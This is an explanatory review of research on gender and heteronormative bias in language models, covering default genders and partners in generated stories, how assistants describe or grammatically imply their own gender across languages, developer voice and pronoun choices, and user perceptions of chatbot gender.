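# Gender and heteronormative bias in how language models present themselves and in what they write

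## What do gender bias and heteronormativity mean in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write stories, draft letters, rewrite documents and hold conversations. Much of that text includes people, and the model often gives them genders and partners that the user didn't specify. Gender bias in a language model is a systematic skew in how it fills in such details, such as who is the nurse and who is the surgeon, which pronoun a stranger gets, and what gender the model states or implies for itself. Heteronormativity is the assumption that people are heterosexual, and that a couple is a man and a woman, unless someone says otherwise.

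Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, who study how language models handle queer identities, give the field's usual definition of bias as systematic differences in a system's output across social groups, often rooted in historical inequality. Because the differences must be systematic, one story about a female nurse and her husband doesn't show bias. A thousand stories in which the nurse is always a woman with a husband do show a pattern, but we need a standard of comparison to say what it is evidence of.

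### One prompt, several choices

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model from the company Anthropic, for a one-paragraph love story about a nurse, realistic in tone and with named characters. The request leaves gender and orientation open. The answer mostly can't. The nurse needs a name, and most English first names suggest a gender. A pronoun usually follows within a sentence or two. Then the partner needs a name and a pronoun as well, and the two pronouns together make the pair a man and a woman, two women, two men, or a couple in which someone goes by "they". A writer could call the lovers Alex and Robin and avoid pronouns altogether, but that is a choice too, and an unusual one in a love story. (Claude nearly always wrote a heterosexual couple, and hardly ever a male nurse.)

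The model produces these details one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the nurse is named "Sarah", then "her" becomes very likely in the next sentence, so an early choice of name can fix much of what follows. Rios-Sialer pictures the possible answers as a tree, in which each finished story is one path and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose a model makes the nurse a man in 10% of stories and gives him a male partner in 20% of those. Stories with a male couple then make up 2% of the output (0.10 × 0.20), even though neither step looks extreme.

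Drawing tokens in this way is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At 1.0, the value in the nurse study, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower values favour the most likely tokens and so make rare answers rarer. Because of sampling, the same prompt gives a different story each time. Many answers are therefore needed to find a model's default, meaning what it most often writes when the prompt leaves a characteristic open. Rios-Sialer took 200 samples for each version of the prompt.

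The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* treats that corpus as a key source of social bias. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings of answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

The assistant is one of many personas, or characters, that the model can speak as. Developers can set a different one with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) used system prompts to make models speak as a "cis man", a "gay man" and so on, then had a friend ask about holiday plans. In Rios-Sialer's picture, each persona corresponds to particular paths through the tree. The question "what gender is the model?" is awkward because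 the answer can change with the instructions while the underlying program stays the same.

### What a text can reveal about gender and orientation

The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), written by an American expert panel, treats sex, gender and sexual orientation as related but distinct, though everyday speech conflates them. Research on text must also consider the gender of words.

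| Characteristic | What it is | What a text can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical gender | A sorting of nouns into classes that other words must agree with, as in French; English is usually said to have none | Plainly visible, but it is a property of the noun |
| Pronouns and gendered words | "She", "he", "they"; "mother", "Mrs" | Visible, and the usual evidence in English |
| Gender identity | Whether someone identifies as a woman, a man, nonbinary or another gender | Certain only if the text states it; pronouns are a clue |
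| Sex | A cluster of bodily traits, including anatomy, chromosomes and hormones | Seldom anything, unless the text discusses the body |
| Sexual orientation | Attraction, identity and behaviour, which need not match | Certain only if the text states it; a partner's gender is a clue |

Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, add social gender, the expectations that a society attaches to a role. Many people who hear their example, "My cousin is a librarian", picture a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" has a gender in English. The same is true of "nurse", so the love-story prompt can look neutral and still produce skewed results. Cao and Daumé also warn against inferring a person's gender directly from a pronoun, because some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" off it.

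A model's choice of pronoun matters a great deal when it writes about a user or summarises someone's letter, because a wrong pronoun misgenders that person. Misgendering means referring to someone with a gender that the text does not support or that the person does not have. The choice hardly matters for an invented nurse, because there is no real person to misgender.

Sexual orientation is harder to identify than gender. *How to Ensure Inclusivity in Large-Scale General Population Cohort Studies?* (Ballering, Burke and colleagues, 2023) points out that even large health studies measure different parts of it. The UK Biobank counts people's same-sex partners over a lifetime, while the HUNT study in Norway asks how people identify. A story gives less information than either measure. For example, a nurse with a husband may be a bisexual woman. So when researchers report that a model wrote a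 "heterosexual couple", they usually mean that it described a "he" and a "she" in love.

Much of the research also treats gender as binary, as do the models it examines. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) describes a "folk" view that gender is binary, fixed for life and readable from the body. It cites a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, more than 93% of which treated gender as having two values. Those papers therefore provide very little information about people who are neither women nor men.

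### Assumptions and the identities that go unsaid

The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) defines heteronormativity as the assumption that a person is heterosexual, and adds that it involves treating heterosexuality as natural and superior. A language model can show the first part of this definition without the second. For example, it can write every couple as a man and a woman without writing anything hostile about gay people.

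*ProText (2026)*, a test of how models handle gender when they rework existing texts, gives two examples. In one, the writer of a message complained that Emma had broken up with them. The quoted message didn't give the writer's gender, but Google's Gemini wrote "his partner, Emma". In the other, a character named Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and a GPT model changed this to "her husband". Eli is usually a man's name, so the mention of a husband seems to have outweighed it. Cases like these and other unplanned errors together made up 2.2% of the data, so the examples are more useful for showing how the bias works than for estimating how often it occurs.

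Cisnormativity is the parallel assumption that everyone is cisgender (Stanford Medicine, *Cisnormativity*). A cisgender person's gender identity matches the sex they were assigned at birth, while a transgender person's does not. Hafner and colleagues tested for a similar assumption by giving 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and comparing the probabilities each model assigned to "a man", "a woman", "transgender" and other endings. Most of the models tied gender words closely to sex characteristics, and the larger models did so more strongly.

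Both assumptions depend on what a text leaves unsaid. Linguists call a form marked when it carries an extra signal, such as the "-s" on English plurals. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces how scholars extended the idea from grammar to social groups. A marked identity is one that the text states, as in "a gay nurse", while an unmarked one goes unmentioned and so is taken as normal. The paper treats "man" as the unmarked gender in English but notes that markedness depends on context. In nursing, for example, people say "male nurse" far more readily than "female nurse".

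Markedness complicates experiments too. If a model writes differently about "a gay man" than about "a man", the cause might be the word "gay" or the mention of any identity at all. Ghosal and colleagues therefore use three groups: unmarked ("man"), marked but not queer ("cis man"), and queer ("gay man", "trans woman"). When Sosto and colleagues had 14 models complete short sentences about people, the completions were most favourable for unmarked subjects and least favourable for queer ones, with labels such as "straight" or "cisgender" in between. Some of the penalty for queer subjects apparently comes from having any label.

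### Representational harm

Bias in a language model can harm people by denying them resources, which researchers call allocational harm. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction (2024)* describes a hypothetical advertising system that scans social media for married couples and offers them cheap home loans. If the model behind it fails to recognise same-gender marriages, those couples never see the offer. Bias can also cause representational harm, which comes from how a text portrays a group or leaves it out. This would happen if the same model wrote stories based on people's posts and, because it failed to recognise same-gender couples, omitted or garbled them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems (2022)* ties representational harm to beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies, so on that reading a skewed portrayal of a group outside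 such hierarchies, such as cat owners, would not qualify.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) divides representational harm into omission, subordination and stereotyping. The study collected 500,000 short stories from five models from 2023, using prompts about American classrooms, workplaces and relationships that didn't specify gender, race or orientation. The models are old, but the stories are still good illustrations.

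Omission means that a group appears too rarely or not at all. In stories from four of the five models, fewer than 0.5% of characters had nonbinary pronouns. Subordination means that members of a group appear mostly in the weaker role. Shieh and colleagues tested for it with prompts that had two unequal roles, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Female characters were more often the star in classroom stories but tended to get the weaker role in workplace stories. Some results that combined gender with ethnicity were far more extreme. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 made "Juan" the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once.

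Stereotyping attaches a fixed trait to a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory (2025)* gives the example "Gay men are not very masculine". Ghosal and colleagues describe a broader, related problem they call narrow representation, in which a group appears in only a limited range of stories. When they asked Google's Gemma 3 model a holiday question, the "cis man" talked about a small gathering at his parents' house, while the "gay man" talked about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither answer is wrong, and many gay men have had a relative ask something similar. It becomes a problem if gay characters keep having this conversation while other characters talk about their holiday plans.

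Other papers classify these harms differently. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook (2025)* lists erasing, demeaning and stereotyping groups, and denying people the chance to identify themselves. "Erasing" is close to omission, but "demeaning" also covers hate speech, which subordination in Shieh and colleagues' sense does not require. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP (2021)* notes that a demeaning remark can hurt its reader immediately, whereas erasure and stereotyping show up mainly across many texts. Erasure and stereotyping can also reinforce each other, since a group that seldom appears has few chances to be shown as anything but its stereotype.

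### Biased compared with what?

To say that a group appears "too rarely" is to have some proper share in mind, and researchers use at least three.

The simplest standard is equal shares, with as many male nurses as female ones. It needs no outside data, and Rios-Sialer's measure of diversity is highest when the categories are evenly balanced. But the shares depend on how many categories there are. With two genders, each should get half of the characters. If nonbinary people are added as a third category, each should get a third, which is many times nonbinary people's share of any population on record.

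The second standard is a group's share of a real population. Shieh and colleagues compare their characters with the US Census using a representation ratio, a group's share of the characters divided by its share of the population, so that 1 is a match. The result depends on which population is chosen. The National Academies cite an estimate that 5.6% of US adults identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender in 2020, but the figure for the youngest adults, born from the late 1990s on, was 15.9%. A model that gave such identities to 6% of its characters would be close to the right share for a cast of all ages but well below it for a story set among students. The standard can also be criticized in principle, because a strictly proportional model would keep small groups almost invisible even if it matched the population exactly. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* argues that the aim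 in removing erasure is for actual diversity to be present "independent of statistical presence".

The third standard is human writing, either the text a model learned from or what people write when given the same task. Cheng and colleagues compared self-descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote as Black or white people with American crowd workers' answers to the same prompts. The models' versions contained more words from lists of racial stereotypes. Such a comparison can show that a model has added something beyond what people write, but not whether human writing is itself fair. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* finds that English-language text mentions powerful groups more often and leaves subordinate ones relatively invisible, so a model that imitated it perfectly would reproduce that imbalance.

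The standards can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model writes 1,000 love stories about nurses, all set in one country. The nurse is a man in 12% of the stories, and the couple is same-sex in 2%. In that country, 12% of nurses are men and 5% of nurses' relationships are same-sex. In the country's published romances about nurses, 3% of the nurses are men and 2% of the couples are same-sex.

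The model's nurses match the population's gender split exactly. That split is far from equal, but it includes four times as many men as human novelists write. The model's couples match the novelists' exactly and fall well short of the population. Someone who wants the stories to resemble the country would therefore change only the couples, while someone who only wants the model to be no more biased than its source material would change neither.

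## What gender does a language model give itself?

A model writing a love story in English can hardly avoid using pronouns that give its characters a gender. When it writes about itself, it can leave gender out, because "I" is the same for everyone. The best-known assistants also deny having a gender when asked. Gender can still appear in other ways, such as a forced choice between "male" and "female", a verb ending, a name, or a voice that the developer picked. The standards for invented characters don't apply here, because there is no population of chatbots with known genders to compare the results with. A more useful test is whether the model's denial is consistent with the rest of what it writes.

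### What models answer when asked

Voice assistants denied having a gender before ChatGPT was released. For *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) asked three of them about their gender. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant replied that they had none, and Apple's Siri claimed to be "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". For *What gender is ChatGPT?*, an article in the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna, Karolina Drożdż asked ChatGPT which gender it identified with, and it replied similarly that it was "an artificial intelligence, not a physical being".

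A model's answer to a question about its gender shows what users who ask will be told, but not how the model writes when nobody asks. The answer also can't reveal a hidden gender identity, because the model produces it by the same word-by-word prediction as the story about the nurse.

Some people try to get past models' denial that they have a gender by allowing only two answers. In Opper's *Are you rather a boy or a girl?*, an online poll of AI models, eight of eleven models chose "Boy", including GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude. All eleven also wrote that they had no gender, and all but one called the choice arbitrary. Claude Fable 5 based its choice on its name, which is traditionally masculine in French. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose "Girl" because earlier voice assistants had female voices. In a larger poll in Japanese, Opper's *各AIは自分自身の性別をどう定義するか?* ("How does each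 AI define its own gender?"), 31 of 49 votes were for male.

I wouldn't read much into either result. Eleven coin tosses give eight or more heads about 11% of the time. Both polls ran only once and listed the male option first. Grok 4.3 wrote that it was selecting "option A" simply because it had to vote for something. Some models also appear more than once in the Japanese poll and gave inconsistent answers. Claude Sonnet 4 chose male once and female twice, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 chose each once.

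The models' reasons are just as inconsistent. Several said they chose female because Siri and Alexa had female voices, but Claude Haiku 4.5 said it chose male because voice assistants usually have "masculine identifiers", which is historically incorrect. These explanations look more like justifications for a choice than accounts of how the model made it.

A forced choice can also magnify a tiny difference. Suppose that a model free to give any answer would say "no gender" 98% of the time, "male" 1.5% and "female" 0.5%. If the rules exclude "no gender" and the other two answers keep their proportions, the model will answer "male" in 75% of runs. This would look like a strong preference for "male", even though the model almost never claims a gender when it can choose not to.

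A better study would ask each model hundreds of times, include a version with "neither" as an option, and swap the order of the answers. The swap matters because a model that picks whichever option comes first in 80% of runs would look 80% male in Opper's layout and 20% male with the order reversed.

Researchers have also repeatedly measured how masculine or feminine a model's description of itself is, using the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1970s questionnaire in which people rate how well words such as "assertive" and "gentle" describe them. Some words count towards a masculine score and others towards a feminine one. In *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), models tended to be classified as "undifferentiated", the category for people who score low on both scales. They leaned slightly towards masculine, and no run was classified as feminine.

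*On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) gives the scores for one model at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Feminine score | Masculine score | Feminine minus masculine | Standard deviation of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 4.70 | 5.00 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.90 | 5.40 | −0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 5.04 | 5.20 | −0.16 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 leaned masculine at every temperature, but always within the range scored as neither masculine nor feminine. At temperature 1.0, the gap was about half as large as the typical variation between runs. The scale measures stereotyped traits rather than gender identity, so an assistant whose training made it confident and analytical gets masculine points for those traits, as many women do. Both studies used models that are several generations old, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

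*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) tests this less directly, by measuring how much the answers that models write without a persona differ in meaning from those they write as people of different genders, ages and races. In one of its comparisons, the answers without a persona were closest to the male persona's in two of five models and to the female persona's in another two. They were furthest from the nonbinary persona's in four of the five.

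One reading is that the assistant speaks as a man or a woman unless told otherwise. Another is that a nonbinary identity is marked, so naming it in the prompt may change what the answer is about more than "male" or "female" does. The label "gay man" had a similar effect in Ghosal and colleagues' holiday example.

### Verbs that need a gender

A model that says it has no gender can avoid implying one more easily in English than in Polish, where past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender. "I did" is "zrobiłem" for a man and "zrobiłam" for a woman. Some adjectives also change, including the word for "ready" ("gotowy" or "gotowa"). A model can write "I've checked your letter and I'm ready to continue" in English without implying any gender, but a direct Polish translation needs a gendered form for both "checked" and "ready".

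A model can avoid choosing between masculine and feminine in Polish by using the present tense, which has no gender in the first person ("robię", "I do"), or the neuter past form "zrobiłom", which is very rare. But an assistant often has to describe what it has just done, and the masculine and feminine past forms are the natural way to do that.

Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that a language model has no stable grammatical "I" of its own. It infers one from the context, often by copying the user's forms, and may shift between masculine and feminine. This is plausible, since a conversation full of feminine first-person verbs should make another one more likely. But Dawidek's data concern how software splits Polish words into tokens, and Dawidek says that the stability of the grammatical "I" would need a separate study of longer conversations.

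Drożdż documents one case of the inconsistency. After denying that it had a gender, ChatGPT used a feminine Polish form for itself when offering to help choose face creams. (The English translation of the article loses the feminine ending.) When Drożdż asked why, ChatGPT replied that it chose the form to suit the context, that Polish often associates feminine forms "with helping and advising", and that it would find the masculine more appropriate for "neutral or technical" subjects.

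Drożdż concludes that the model presents itself as a woman when giving beauty tips and as a man when discussing science. The chat supports only the first claim, because the second rests on the model's prediction about itself. Dawidek's idea of mirroring also suggests another explanation for the feminine form. If Drożdż's own messages contained feminine verbs, ChatGPT may have copied them rather than responded to the topic of creams.

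A Russian example suggests the opposite. In *Complaint Regarding Role Logic Violation in ChatGPT (Plus Subscription)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reports having asked ChatGPT to play a female character. When presenting a search result, it wrote "нашёл", the masculine form of "found", instead of the feminine "нашла". It then apologised as if it had wrongly written the feminine form. The customer thought the model had confused its search output with the character's speech. If so, ChatGPT may default to the masculine in Russian when it stops playing a role, but one complaint can't establish that.

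These anecdotes show that a model can deny having a gender and then use one, or lose one it was told to keep, but they don't show how often this happens. Grammar may be the easiest way to study this properly. A short program can count gendered endings in thousands of answers, and nobody has to ask the model about gender, so the standard denial doesn't interfere. To separate the two explanations of Drożdż's chat, a researcher could independently vary the topic (face creams or engine repairs) and the user's own verb endings (masculine or feminine). If the model's endings matched the user's whatever the topic, mirroring would explain them.

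The same method would suit other languages. Hebrew and Hindi mark the speaker's gender even in the present tense, so a model has fewer ways to avoid choosing a gender than in Polish. In Hindi, for example, "I do" is "karta hoon" for a man and "karti hoon" for a woman. Arabic verbs have one form for "I", but adjectives that describe the speaker still mark gender. Japanese has several words for "I", and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that the choice between them affects which gender people perceive in ChatGPT.

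### Names and roles

The denial comes from the standard assistant character, but a model can also speak as other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly three openly available models stay in the assistant's character. When told to act as a lawyer, an unmodified model would typically still identify as an AI and offer legal advice as one. Lu and colleagues then pushed each model's internal activity away from the pattern typical of the assistant while it wrote. A slight push made the models more likely to take on their roles completely, and a stronger one often made them write in a mystical or theatrical style.

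The test questions included "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" A model that answers the second question as a human lawyer needs a human name, and most human names suggest a gender. Lu and colleagues' experiment shows how a model can lose its identity as an AI. It doesn't show whether the model usually plays the lawyer as a man, because they scored how completely the model took on the role and not which gender it adopted.

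Models can also drift out of the assistant's character without any such intervention. Lu and colleagues saw this mainly in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in ones that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. This is a problem for studying self-reported gender through long interviews, because repeated questions about what the model "really" is may shift the persona the interviewer is trying to describe.

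Playing a role also differs from writing a character in a story. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke down the internal activity of a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the model's activity when it acted as the ordinary assistant, played one of four personas (a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and wrote stories. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant that the story characters lacked. In the model's middle and later layers, features that bring out the assistant were still partly active during role-play but inactive during storytelling.

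Danilov and colleagues didn't measure gender either, but their result is a reason not to treat a model's characters as evidence about the model. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman may not play a woman when a user tells it to speak as a nurse. Researchers should count the two cases separately, with prompts that don't supply a name, because a user who writes "Jane" has already chosen the gender. How users perceive a chatbot's gender is a separate question. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), people rated their chat partner on a scale from "very masculine" to "very feminine" after each conversation.

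### Voices and pronouns chosen by developers

Companies largely determined the gender of voice assistants. Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant together had an estimated 92.4% of the US market for smartphone assistants, according to Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*, and all four traditionally had female-sounding voices. *I'm a virtual assistant so I don't have pronouns* (Costa, Ribas and Carvalhais, 2023) connects this feminisation with the effort to make assistants seem human. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which more than 75% of text-based chatbots also presented as female, judging by their names, pictures and descriptions.

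The companies' own guidelines fit poorly with those designs. Amazon's branding rules stated that Alexa had no gender identity, but called Alexa "she" in the same sentence. Apple told developers not to use gendered pronouns for Siri, and Google advised developers against gendering its assistant. Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 of users' reviews and forum posts in March 2021 and counted the pronouns that referred to each assistant. They also asked each assistant 100 everyday questions, such as "Do you have kids?", and had two researchers mark which answers sounded human.

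| Assistant | Name | Default voice | "She" or "her", share of pronouns | "It", share of pronouns | Answers that sounded human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | A woman's name | Female, with no alternative | 70–77% | 20–27% | 22% |
| Siri | A woman's name | Female in 17 of 21 languages | 81% | 11% | 12% |
| Google Assistant | Neutral | Female, with a male alternative | 11–37% | 55–80% | 47% |

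(The ranges cover different websites.) Google Assistant gave the most human-sounding answers, yet it was the only one of the three that people mostly called "it". Its vocabulary was also slightly closer to a list of female words than that of the other two. It didn't have a woman's name, so I suspect that names did more than wording to make people say "she". But the three products differ in many ways, and the name can't be the only cause, because people called Google Assistant "she" far more often than "he" even though its name is neutral. By 2021 it denied having any gender but had a female voice by default.

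Companies have since given users more of the choice. In March 2021 Apple announced that people would pick Siri's voice during setup, as a UNESCO report had recommended. ChatGPT offers feminine, masculine and more neutral voices, with names such as Ember, Sol and Juniper, which TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* contrasts with the earlier female defaults. But UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), a commentary from an Australian university, argues that the problem persists and that the EU's AI Act won't treat most assistants as high risk. Both accounts can be right, since one popular product's range of voices is weak evidence about the whole market. Settling the matter would take an updated version of the 2020 count that also covers companion apps, in which users talk to a fictional friend or partner.

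Developers now also publish documents on how their models should behave. In the constitution for Claude, Anthropic refers to the model as "it". *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes its explanation that the pronoun makes no claim about Claude's nature and doesn't imply that Claude is "a mere object". According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic allows that "it" may be the wrong choice and that Claude may come to prefer something else during training. The quoted passages are about whether Claude is a thing or possibly a someone, and they touch on gender only indirectly, because "it" avoids "he" and "she". OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes a chain of command for reconciling conflicting instructions. Such rules matter when a user assigns the model a gendered character,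 as the Russian customer did.

A developer's statement is also only a statement of intent. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its training methods are "imperfect and imprecise" and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the description. The choice of "it" also only tells other people how to refer to Claude in English. A model writing "I checked your letter" in Polish still has to choose a gendered verb ending.

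## What gender do users perceive in a model, and does it change how they act?

A model can deny having a gender and still seem masculine or feminine to users. In English, "I" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, so the impression has to come from things like tone and subject matter. Some researchers have told models to sound masculine or feminine and asked people what they noticed. Others have asked people what gender they perceive in an ordinary chatbot, and the results depend heavily on which answer options the researchers offered. In other experiments, researchers openly give an AI a gender and measure whether people treat it differently.

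### Models told to sound masculine or feminine

For *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 US adults chat with language models in October 2026. Each person had five three-minute chats with the same model, which was GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Before each chat, the software picked a random number from 0 to 6 and put it in the model's system prompt. The prompt defined 0 as "very masculine" language, 3 as neither masculine nor feminine, and 6 as "very feminine". It gave no examples, so what counted as masculine or feminine language was left to the model.

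The participants knew their partners were AI agents, and the rules barred them from asking about gender. After each chat, they rated the partner on the same seven-point scale and explained their rating. There were 5,264 usable chats.

| What the prompt asked for | Number in the prompt | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | 1.36 |
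| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| Neither | 3 | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | 1.49 |

Each step in the prompt raised the mean rating, but the ratings covered a much narrower range than the prompts. "Very masculine" partners averaged 1.76, closest to "slightly masculine", and "very feminine" partners averaged 4.27, closest to "slightly feminine". These two means still differ by a large amount, about 1.7 standard deviations.

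Some people may have perceived strong masculinity or femininity even though the averages are close to the midpoint. If six people in ten rate a partner 1 and the other four rate it 3, the mean is 1.8, almost the same as if everyone had chosen 2. The standard deviations suggest plenty of disagreement of this kind. The ends of the scale also push averages towards the midpoint, because anyone who disagrees that a partner is "very masculine" can only give a higher number. Fadaei and colleagues add that some people seemed reluctant to endorse stereotypes, and that people may differ in what they mean by "slightly" and "very".

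Under the "neither" prompt, the mean rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3. With a standard error of 0.05, this lean is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median rating was exactly 3. Fadaei and colleagues also caution that this isn't an unprompted baseline, because a model told to be neither masculine nor feminine is following an instruction about gender. It might, for example, drop its usual friendly phrases and sound terse, which many participants took as masculine.

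The topic of a chat affected perceived gender mainly under the masculine prompts, where people rated chats about sports as the most masculine, followed by commuting and then relationships. These differences mostly disappeared under the feminine prompts. Among the models, GPT-5.5 generally came across as the least masculine under masculine prompts, and Mistral Medium 3.5 as the most feminine under feminine ones.

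Women and men gave similar ratings at the extremes, but women rated the partners as slightly more masculine under the three middle prompts. For the "neither" prompt, the p-value for this difference was 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. One such result is weak evidence when there are seven prompt levels to compare.

The written explanations suggest that participants reacted to both style and subject matter. Models with feminine prompts wrote longer messages that included "aww", "sweetie" and "darling", which some participants found warm and others found annoying. Models with masculine prompts wrote shorter, more direct messages, which struck people as "logical" or "rude". One person rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Another took football as a masculine cue, then recalled that she,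 a woman, had watched a game the day before. Fadaei and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and didn't count how often each cue came up.

Nine in ten participants said at the end that their partner had seemed to be an AI, so people can evidently perceive a gender in a model without mistaking it for a human.

### How people see an ordinary chatbot

The best recent figures on chatbots without a gender prompt come from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 46.6% said the chatbots seemed "ungendered", 25.1% said more male than female, and 15.7% said more female than male. The other options were "both male and female" and "unsure". Voices can't explain much of this, because 86.6% of these users relied mainly on text. The participants had volunteered for an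 online research platform, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people in Britain.

Older experiments seem to give very different results. In *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, Wong and Kim (2023) ran five preregistered studies with 1,552 people soon after ChatGPT became famous. In the first, people watched a short video of ChatGPT doing something useful, such as summarising an article or helping with code, and 75% chose "male" when they had to choose between "male" and "female". In the second, people watched ChatGPT explain Hegel's philosophy. Among those who were also offered "neutral", 93% chose it, 7% chose male and nobody chose female.

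Two more studies tried to measure people's impressions indirectly by asking them to invent a human first name for ChatGPT and then say which gender the name suggested. In the larger study, 69% of the 400 participants gave a name they considered male. The most common name was "Chad", probably because it sounds like "chat". Excluding names that began with "Ch" barely changed the result.

| Study | Answers available | Male | Female | Neutral or ungendered |
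| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and Kim, first study | Male or female | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Wong and Kim, second study | Male, neutral or female | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Wong and Kim, larger naming study | Any human first name | 69% | 17% | 15% |
| Enock and Margetts | Five options, including "ungendered" | 25.1% | 15.7% | 46.6% |

Removing the neutral answer can turn a small lean into a large majority, as in the polls that made models choose between "boy" and "girl". The British survey would look quite different if it had counted only the people who picked one gender, 62% of whom picked male. Wong and Kim did leave out everyone who gave a neutral answer when they calculated their pooled estimate of 74% male.

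Wong and Kim removed the middle option because they thought people might use it to hide a faint association. Those people might find the association too slight to mention, or think "neutral" was the proper thing to say about a machine. The naming studies give this some support, since few participants avoided a gendered name, but asking for a human name almost forces a gender too. A forced choice is useful for finding out which way people lean when they have to guess, but researchers need to offer "none" as an answer to find out how many people have any gender in mind.

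People who choose the midpoint of a scale from masculine to feminine might mean "no gender", "some of each" or "don't know". *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a decade of research on how people perceive the gender of robots, chatbots and other agents, and found no agreed way of measuring it. Most studies relied on a binary view of gender. A third of the studies gave an agent a gender without checking whether people perceived it, but people may not perceive the gender a designer intended. The robot Pepper, for example, may come across as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West.

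### Why a chatbot might seem male

Wong and Kim considered two explanations for why people tended to see ChatGPT as male. People might assume that an unfamiliar, human-like thing is male, as they tend to with "faces" in electrical outlets and tea kettles. Or they might link men with competence and women with warmth. ChatGPT would then seem male because the videos showed it being competent. Only the second explanation predicts that a warmer ChatGPT would seem female.

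In their last study, Wong and Kim therefore showed 300 people one of two videos. In one, ChatGPT summarised text, and in the other it gave a user emotional support. The emotional support video made it seem more female by 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. It also reversed the overall lean, with only 31% of that group on the male side of the scale. (The paper labels the low end of this scale "definitely female", but its text consistently treats low scores as male, so the label is probably a slip.)

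This result supports the stereotype explanation, though it rests on one video of each kind. *A Cracked Mirror* also supports it, since masculine partners seemed less masculine when they talked about relationships. This effect could also help explain why some British users see chatbots as female. In the survey, 31% of weekly users said they sought personal or emotional support from a chatbot at least occasionally. Enock and Margetts didn't report whether these were the same people who perceived it as female, but anyone could check in their published data.

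### Ten ways to say "I" in Japanese

In Japanese, researchers can change a speaker's apparent gender by replacing only the word for "I". For *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds showed 201 people ten silent videos of a conversation with ChatGPT, which they called only "the AI". People saw it answer questions about Mount Fuji, talk about its taste in sushi or tell a story about the seaside, depending on their date of birth. The researchers instructed it to use a different word for "I" in each video and kept the rest of the conversation nearly the same. The answer options distinguished "ambiguous", meaning a mixture of feminine and masculine, from "genderless".

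| Word for "I" | Who typically uses it | How ChatGPT came across |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Watashi*, written in kanji | Anyone, in public | Mostly ambiguous or genderless, sometimes feminine |
| *Watashi*, written phonetically | Women, in private | More feminine, but still partly ambiguous |
| *Atashi* | Women, in private; more feminine than *watashi* | Feminine |
| *Boku* | Men | Masculine |
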